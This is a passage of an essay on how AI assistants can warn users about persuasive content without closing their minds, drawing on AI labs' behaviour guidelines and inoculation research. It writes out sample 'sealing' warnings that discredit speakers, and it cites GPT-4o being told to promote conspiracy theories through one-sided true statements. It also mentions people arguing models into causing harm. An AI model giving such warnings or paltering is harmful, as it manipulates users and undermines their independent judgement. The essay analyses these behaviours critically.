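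*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may still raise things the user has overlooked. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

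OpenAI therefore allows some warnings that nobody asked for, but it limits them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese report comparing the new Model Spec with the previous version, notes a rule against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It also describes a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than just ordering the cake or refusing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

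By these standards, the remark about campaigners and lamb looks like a violation. The user asked about the price of meat, not about its critics, and the assistant took a side on a moral question. A warning about a fraudulent invoice would be fine, since it serves a goal the user plainly has. Other cases are harder. For example, a user who asks for an overview of the debate about meat might reasonably want to know that both campaigners and the meat industry choose their pictures carefully. The email and cake examples give little guidance on such cases, because in both examples the user's wishes more or less settle what to do. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

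Constantin notes that most of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can alter. A supermarket that builds a shopping assistant on OpenAI's model, for example, might want it to say something reassuring about meat. OpenAI (2025) also set firmer limits, promising not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the new version of the Spec keeps these red lines. They would presumably rule out inventing scandals about vegetarian campaigners, but it is less clear that they would rule out an accurate but one-sided warning. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

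Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar rules with a different emphasis. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, which permits useful warnings. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Where the evidence on a factual question is clear, though, Claude should say so plainly.

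Anthropic also protects some values inside the model. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, Anthropic wants Claude to take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Claude may explore unusual moral conclusions in discussion but should act conventionally. This is quite close to inoculation, and Anthropic has a good reason for it, because people do try to argue models into helping them cause harm. These values are also far more basic than a preference for lamb. But a model that has learned to distrust arguments against widely shared values might apply the lesson too broadly and pass its distrust on to users who bring it an unfamiliar moral argument. This is a conjecture about training, and Anthropic does not intend this effect. Anthropic hopes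 that if Claude ever understands ethics better than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too.

The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test should detect an assistant that was secretly promoting meat for the industry, but it would miss the well-meaning assistant in the example, which could openly say that it had mentioned the campaigners' footage to protect the user from manipulation.

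## What separates a warning that protects from one that seals a belief?

A century before McGuire's experiments, the philosopher John Stuart Mill saw the same weakness in beliefs that nobody attacks. In the chapter "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion" in *On Liberty* (1859), he observed that people who hold an opinion on authority often can't defend it against even superficial objections. If discussion does reach them, their beliefs tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument".

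McGuire gave people a version of the opposing argument that was too weak to overcome their belief, and counted the treatment as a success if the belief survived a later attack. Mill, by contrast, thought that a belief no argument can affect is a prejudice, even if it is true. He also thought it was not enough to hear objections from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and together with their refutations, which is very like a prebunk. He wrote that people must hear objections in their most persuasive form, from others who believe them and "do their very utmost for them".

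His reason was that on moral and political questions, most of the case for an opinion consists of showing why its rivals are wrong. Someone who doesn't know the best case for a rival opinion has no good grounds for preferring their own, even if their own is correct.

Van der Linden and colleagues, by contrast, describe inoculation as exposure to a weak version of a "(false) claim". The word "false" matters because people lose little by first meeting a weak version of a false claim, but if the claim is true, they have practised dismissing something they should have learned from.

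Mill's standard is too demanding to apply to every warning. Nobody has time to hear a committed defender of each view they reject, and a bank that warns its customers about a phishing email doesn't need to present the best case for trusting it. But his objection and the experiments on inoculation both suggest questions to ask about a warning.

| Test | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Does the warning name a fault the user can check, or only a conclusion to resist? | Experiments show that explanations protect better; the claim that they leave people more open is a philosophical argument |
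| Does it state the best version of the argument? | Mostly Mill's argument |
| Does it address the argument or discredit the speaker? | Experiments and philosophical argument |
| Does it say what would be a good reason to change one's mind? | Mostly philosophical argument |
| Would the AI give the same warning about arguments for the majority view, and for its own? | Experiments show that people apply double standards; that an AI should avoid them is a philosophical argument |
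| Do sound arguments still move people afterwards? | Only an experiment can answer this, but somebody has to judge which arguments are sound |

Users can answer the first four questions by reading a single warning, but someone has to compare several to find out whether an AI treats both sides alike.

### The reasons for each test

**One difference is whether the warning names a fault the user can check.** If a warning says that some footage comes from an unusually bad farm, the user can check whether the farm is typical. If it is, the warning was wrong and the footage deserves attention. A user who hears only that the conclusion is wrong has nothing to look up and must rely on the speaker, even when the argument could be checked. Explanations also seem to protect people better. In experiments by Maertens and colleagues, a booster that explained a manipulation technique strengthened resistance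 more than one that repeated the warning. But those experiments measured only resistance to manipulation, so they don't show that explanations keep people open to good arguments.

One difference is whether the warning presents the best version of the opposing argument. People who have refuted a weak version may think they have refuted the strong one. *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information* (Albarracín and Mitchell, 2004) describes an experiment by Tormala and Petty in which participants resisted a message that the researchers had described as either strong or weak. Those who thought they had resisted a strong message were more certain of their attitudes afterwards. A warning that presents a weak argument as the best one available could therefore leave people more certain than they should be. One check is to ask whether the argument's defenders would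 accept the warning's summary as their own.

People can learn to notice when somebody has replaced an argument with a weaker one. In the video experiments by Biddlestone and colleagues, a prebunk about this "straw man" fallacy improved viewers' discernment, but another, about moving the goalposts, seemed to make viewers distrust all the relevant content.

**A protective warning targets the argument rather than the speaker.** Discrediting a speaker makes people less willing to believe whatever the speaker says next, including true statements. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), an AI tried to correct misconceptions held by 2,144 people, some of whom were first warned that the AI was politically biased. The warning significantly reduced how far the AI moved people away from their misconceptions, and a mild version reduced it about as much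 as a strong one. Both versions differed significantly in effect from a message about bias in no particular direction, so the accusation of taking sides may be what matters. This could also explain why the more general warnings about AI in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues had no reliable effect on persuasion.

Suspicion of a speaker is sometimes useful. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* cites a study in which people who distrusted the American government's motives for invading Iraq in 2003 were less likely than others to believe false reports about the war that had been retracted. A fair warning can therefore mention a speaker's conflict of interest, particularly when the user has to take the speaker's word for a claim. It should also identify which parts of the case don't depend on the speaker's honesty.

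One difference is that a protective warning says what evidence should change people's minds. If no possible evidence would count against a belief, no evidence can count in its favour either. Naming the evidence also lets listeners hold the speaker to it later. The cult leader in Nguyen's example could not safely say what would show that ghosts from Mars do not exist, because a follower might go and find it.

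Some experimental evidence suggests that people will look for evidence that could prove them wrong if asked. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), participants worked on a police case whose materials pointed towards one suspect. Researchers told some of them to look for what would prove a theory of the case false, then asked everyone to propose investigative steps. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have repeated their instructions, though they think this is unlikely to explain the results. Even if they are right, it is easier to propose a test of a belief than to give the belief up.

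**A warning that protects holds both sides to the same standard.** People usually find fault more readily with evidence they dislike. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 662 people rated the quality of two studies of violent video games. Those who believed such games are harmful gave an average of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that found none. Sceptics gave 3.36 to the study that found an effect and 4.15 to the one that didn't. An assistant that learns from human judgements could learn the same double standard, and its warnings could then favour one side even if every statement in them were true.

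Telling the assistant to be fair may not be enough. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reviews the method of asking people to "consider the opposite" before they judge. The method may reduce bias only because people split the difference between two answers, or choose a middle one when they feel unsure, which makes their judgments more moderate but not always more accurate. A more reliable check is to give the assistant two texts that have the same fault and opposite conclusions, and see whether it points out the fault in both. It should apply the same standard to each text, though its verdicts may differ if one side has better evidence.

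**Whether sound arguments still work.** Trials with headlines are somewhat encouraging. In *Does protection come at a cost?*, Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest tested inoculation on items drawn at random from a collection of real headlines. Inoculation led people to rate fake news as less accurate without changing their ratings of true news or making them more cynical. It worked better on headlines that used more manipulation strategies, and the researchers conclude that its benefits may be more limited than others have assumed.

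In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a briefing that included the reminder about persuasion and falsehood did not change belief in true claims. The chance that a participant would rate a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, although the main measure of discernment did not improve significantly. Neither trial tested whether people stayed open to good arguments against their own views.

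### A warning about an essay

Suppose that a user is about to read an essay arguing that it is wrong to eat animals, and asks an assistant what to watch out for. The user eats meat, as most people do. This answer would help to seal the user's belief:

> Animal rights activists are experts at making people feel guilty. The writer will describe the worst things that happen in slaughterhouses so that you stop thinking clearly, and will claim that animals matter as much as people, which is absurd. Humans have always eaten meat and nearly everyone is comfortable with it, so don't worry if the essay upsets you.

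A protective answer would be longer:

> The strongest argument goes roughly like this. It is wrong to cause serious suffering without a good reason. Producing most meat causes serious suffering, and most people with a varied diet could be healthy without it. Enjoying the taste isn't a good enough reason, so they should stop eating it. This argument can hold even if people matter much more than animals. It matters whether the evidence comes from typical farms or the worst ones, and whether the essay objects only to suffering or also to killing, because an objection to painless killing needs a separate argument. Defenders of meat often reply that animals' interests count for very little, or that we should improve farms instead of giving up meat. If the evidence is typical of the meat you buy and you find these replies unconvincing, you have a good reason to change your mind. If your meat comes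 from farms that avoid these problems, the argument about suffering may not apply to it.

The next table applies the tests to both answers.

| Test | Sealing answer | Protective answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fault to check | None. It predicts that the essay will be upsetting, which would also be true of a sound essay | Untypical farms, or an argument about suffering that the writer stretches to cover killing |
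| Best version | No. It refutes a claim that the argument doesn't need | Yes, for the argument from suffering, though the writer may rely on animal rights instead |
| Argument or speaker | It attacks activists as a group | It deals with the argument |
| Reason to change one's mind | None | Typical evidence and no convincing reply |
| Same standard for both sides | Unclear without another warning to compare | Unclear without another warning to compare |
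| Sound arguments still work | Doubtful, but only a trial could show it | Likely, but only a trial could show it |

The answer that seals the belief is partly right, since activists do choose shocking material. But it is harmful because it treats the reader's distress as a sign of manipulation, so the essay will seem to confirm the warning whether or not its argument is good.

The protective answer itself risks persuading some users before they open the essay, because it states the case against eating meat more fully than the replies. This is hard to avoid when somebody asks about that particular argument, but an assistant that presented only one side's arguments this fully would be promoting that side.

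### A warning about an advertisement

Now suppose that the same user is about to watch an advertisement from a group of beef producers. It shows cattle on a green hillside while a farmer says that they live well and that beef gives children the iron they need. An assistant could seal the user's mind against this too:

> This is meat-industry propaganda. The industry cares only about profit and wants you to forget what happens in slaughterhouses. Don't believe a word about happy cows or healthy children.

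A protective answer might read:

> Beef is a good source of iron, and some cattle do spend most of their lives grazing. The advertisement makes a reasonable case if the beef on sale comes from cattle like these. You can check this, for example, by finding out what the welfare label on the packet requires and whether anyone inspects the farms. Children can also get iron from other foods, such as beans and fortified cereals, so the iron in beef doesn't show that they need beef. If inspections show that the animals live as well as the advertisement suggests, you have a good reason to think better of this beef, though not of all meat.

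The sealing answer fails much as before, although this time it would please the campaigners. It names no fault the user could check, leaves out what is true in the advertisement and attacks the industry's motives. It also gives the user no reason to think better of a farm that treats its cattle well. The protective answer meets the first four tests.

Comparing both pairs of answers shows whether the assistant applies the same standard to each side. In the two protective answers, it asks whether the farms are typical. If it asked this about the essay's slaughterhouse but not about the hillside, it would favour the majority view even if everything it said was true. Testers should also find out which view the assistant tends to support. If it usually concludes that eating meat is wrong, they should check that it looks just as hard for faults in the essay.

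But equal treatment is not enough, because an assistant that gave both of the sealing answers would treat the two sides alike and still leave the user unable to learn from either.

A trial could test these warnings without first settling whether it is wrong to eat meat. Researchers could write two versions of the essay with the same moral argument. The honest version would use evidence from typical farms, and the misleading version would present evidence from the worst farms as typical. All readers would have access to the inspection records. Suppose either version lowers approval of eating meat by 10 points out of 100 when readers get no warning. If a warning reduces both effects to 4 points, it has made people more resistant without helping them tell the honest essay from the misleading one. If the honest essay still moves people by 10 points and the misleading one by only 4, the warning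 has worked as it should. The researchers would then repeat the trial with an honest and a misleading version of the advertisement.

### People can resist and stay open

Research by Albarracín and Mitchell suggests that something can help people defend an opinion without making them less open to changing it. They studied defensive confidence, which is how far people believe they can defend their opinions against attack. Their questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I can defend my points of view when I want to".

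In three of the five studies, American students said how much they would like to read texts for and against abortion. One of these studies also asked about euthanasia. The table shows how closely the students' choices followed their opinions. A correlation near 1 means students strongly preferred texts they agreed with, and one near 0 means their opinions hardly affected their choices.

| Study | High defensive confidence | Low defensive confidence |
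|---|---|---|
| 40 students, abortion | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| The same students, euthanasia | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 75 students, abortion | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 193 students, abortion | 0.30 | 0.54 |

More confident people were more willing to read the other side. In the study with 75 students, Albarracín and Mitchell influenced this confidence by asking some students to recall a time when they felt sure that nobody could change their mind, and others a time when they felt that anybody could. Recalling a time when nobody could change their mind made students more willing to read texts they disagreed with.

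The 193 students in the last study then read the text they had chosen. Among the confident students, opinions before and after reading correlated at only 0.37, compared with 0.70 among the others, so the confident ones changed their minds more. The likely reason is that more of them had read the opposing text, although the evidence for this fell just short of significance (p = .055). But among people who had read an opposing text, the more confident ones resisted it better.

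The study measured the students' confidence without trying to change it, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The texts were also deliberately written with strong arguments, and weak ones might not have changed anyone's mind. People can also feel confident without being good at arguing.

Nobody in these studies received an inoculation, but the results give some reason to prefer a warning that tells people what to look for and leaves them feeling able to judge the argument. Warning people that they are easy to fool could make them avoid the argument altogether. Peirce's friend gave this kind of warning by begging him not to read a newspaper in case it changed his mind.

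The psychologist Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues tried to inoculate people against closed-mindedness itself. Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, describes their two experiments and prints the full message. It warns that some producers of online content exploit people's confidence in opinions they already hold. It then lists five mistakes:

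- being too confident in one's position
- failing to consider alternatives
- feeling sure that one understands a position until someone asks for an explanation
- looking only for supporting evidence
- treating all evidence as support

The first experiment included 462 Americans recruited through Reddit, and the second included 464 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. In both, people who read the message scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for opposing evidence and revise one's beliefs. They were also better at telling real headlines from fake ones. In the first experiment, they believed less in conspiracy theories, but the message's direct effect on this belief was smaller in the second.

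Unlike most prebunks, Biddlestone's message asks readers to examine their own thinking as well as other people's. It also says that open-minded thinking doesn't mean doubting everything. This may help explain why it had better results than Banas and Miller's metainoculation, which told people to consider both sides and left them more open to a false conspiracy theory. Biddlestone's message gave readers particular mistakes to look for, whereas a general call to think for oneself can make any official account look suspicious.

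The evidence that open-mindedness caused the improvement is weaker. The paper's title describes the message as improving discernment "indirectly", which means that a statistical model linked the improvement to higher scores for open-minded thinking. People who have just read praise of open-mindedness may describe themselves as more open-minded without having changed. *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction* (Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá, 2026) still describes causal evidence as lacking and proposes an experiment to supply it.

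Neither experiment tested whether a good argument could change participants' minds about something they cared about. One of the message's suggestions, to ask whether a text explains how it avoided the five mistakes, is also too strict, because very few honest texts do this.

### False balance

Giving the best version of every argument might suggest that every argument is a good one. Mill recognised that some subjects don't need this treatment. He wrote that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, so students can learn the proofs without hearing from anyone who denies them. He thought that in other subjects, including the sciences, people need to know why the alternative explanation fails.

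A warning can state an argument fairly without giving it equal weight. The best argument for taking the headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination seriously is that doctors do sometimes discover rare side effects through reports of single cases. A good warning would grant this and explain that investigators then compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people die of the same cause. If there is no difference, the warning should say so plainly. This takes a sentence or two more than a flat denial but gives a worried reader a better answer.

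On a moral question, an assistant often has no comparable result to report. It can say which facts are settled and where thoughtful people still disagree, but it should not treat the size of the majority as proof that the majority is right.

Mill also expected people to agree on more and more truths over time. He welcomed this, and regretted only that they would lose the opponents who had kept them thinking. He wished that teachers would replace those opponents with some "contrivance" that pressed the difficulties on students as forcefully as someone eager to convert them. An AI could do this whenever a user asked. But the user still wouldn't be hearing from someone who sincerely believes the argument, as Mill demanded, so the AI should still encourage them to read the essay.

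### The cost of repeating a harmful claim

A warning can introduce people to a claim they would never have come across, or make the claim more believable. One of PERIL's videos against antisemitism made a claim more believable, even though it taught viewers to recognise the fault in it. An assistant should therefore warn about an argument only when it has some reason to expect that the user will come across it, as in the example, where the user had already mentioned the essay.

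The requirement to state the best version applies only to arguments, and much harmful material contains none. A warning about a campaign of racist abuse need not repeat the insults, and a warning about a fraudulent invoice need only tell the user to phone the company. If a hateful movement offers an argument, such as a misleading crime statistic, the assistant can state the statistic accurately and explain what it leaves out, without repeating the accompanying slogan. Developers would still have to test such warnings, since PERIL's video also contained a reasonable explanation.

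### Lack of time

Most people can't study both sides of every question. Mill imagined an opponent arguing that ordinary people need not try, as long as experts can answer the objections to their beliefs. He replied that even then, the experts must know the objections in their most difficult form, and the objectors must be free to say why an answer fails. Otherwise nobody can know that the answers are satisfactory. He compared leaving the answers to experts with the practice of the Catholic Church of his day, which let trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them but seldom let ordinary members read them.

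An assistant that reads the opposing arguments and gives users only its refutations would play a role similar to the clergy's. It can avoid this role and still save people time by linking to the original argument and to its critics' best replies. A short warning can also do well on most of the tests. For example, before a user reads the essay, the assistant could say only "Check whether the farms it describes are typical. If they are, its argument about suffering deserves a serious answer." This gives readers a possible fault to check for and a reason to change their minds, and they still get the argument from the essay itself.

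The amount of detail in a warning should depend on what is at stake and how easily the person warned can undo a mistake. Someone about to send money to a stranger needs a quick warning more than a balanced one, because an hour's delay does no harm if the payment turns out to be genuine. A warning about a moral argument should be more balanced, because a person who dismisses the argument may never come back to it.

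### Bad actors who pass the tests

A dishonest speaker can learn the tests and write warnings that seem to pass them. Fact-checking would not always expose such a speaker. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information, fact-checking software rated 5.9% of its checkable claims as clearly false. Even in the quarter of these conversations rated most accurate, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

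The invented cigarette advertisement would pass part of the first test, because it uses a real objection that a reader can check, that correlation does not prove causation. But it would not give the best version of the case against smoking, because it leaves out the higher risk among heavier smokers. A reader who had never heard of that evidence would not notice the omission.

Any other reader would do better to ask what evidence would change the company's mind. A refusal to answer would be a reason for suspicion. If the company said that heavier smokers would have to get lung cancer more often, the reader could ask a doctor whether they do. But the company could also demand evidence that nobody can provide, such as an experiment that makes people smoke for thirty years. The tests make such deception harder, but people using them also need sources that the speaker does not control.
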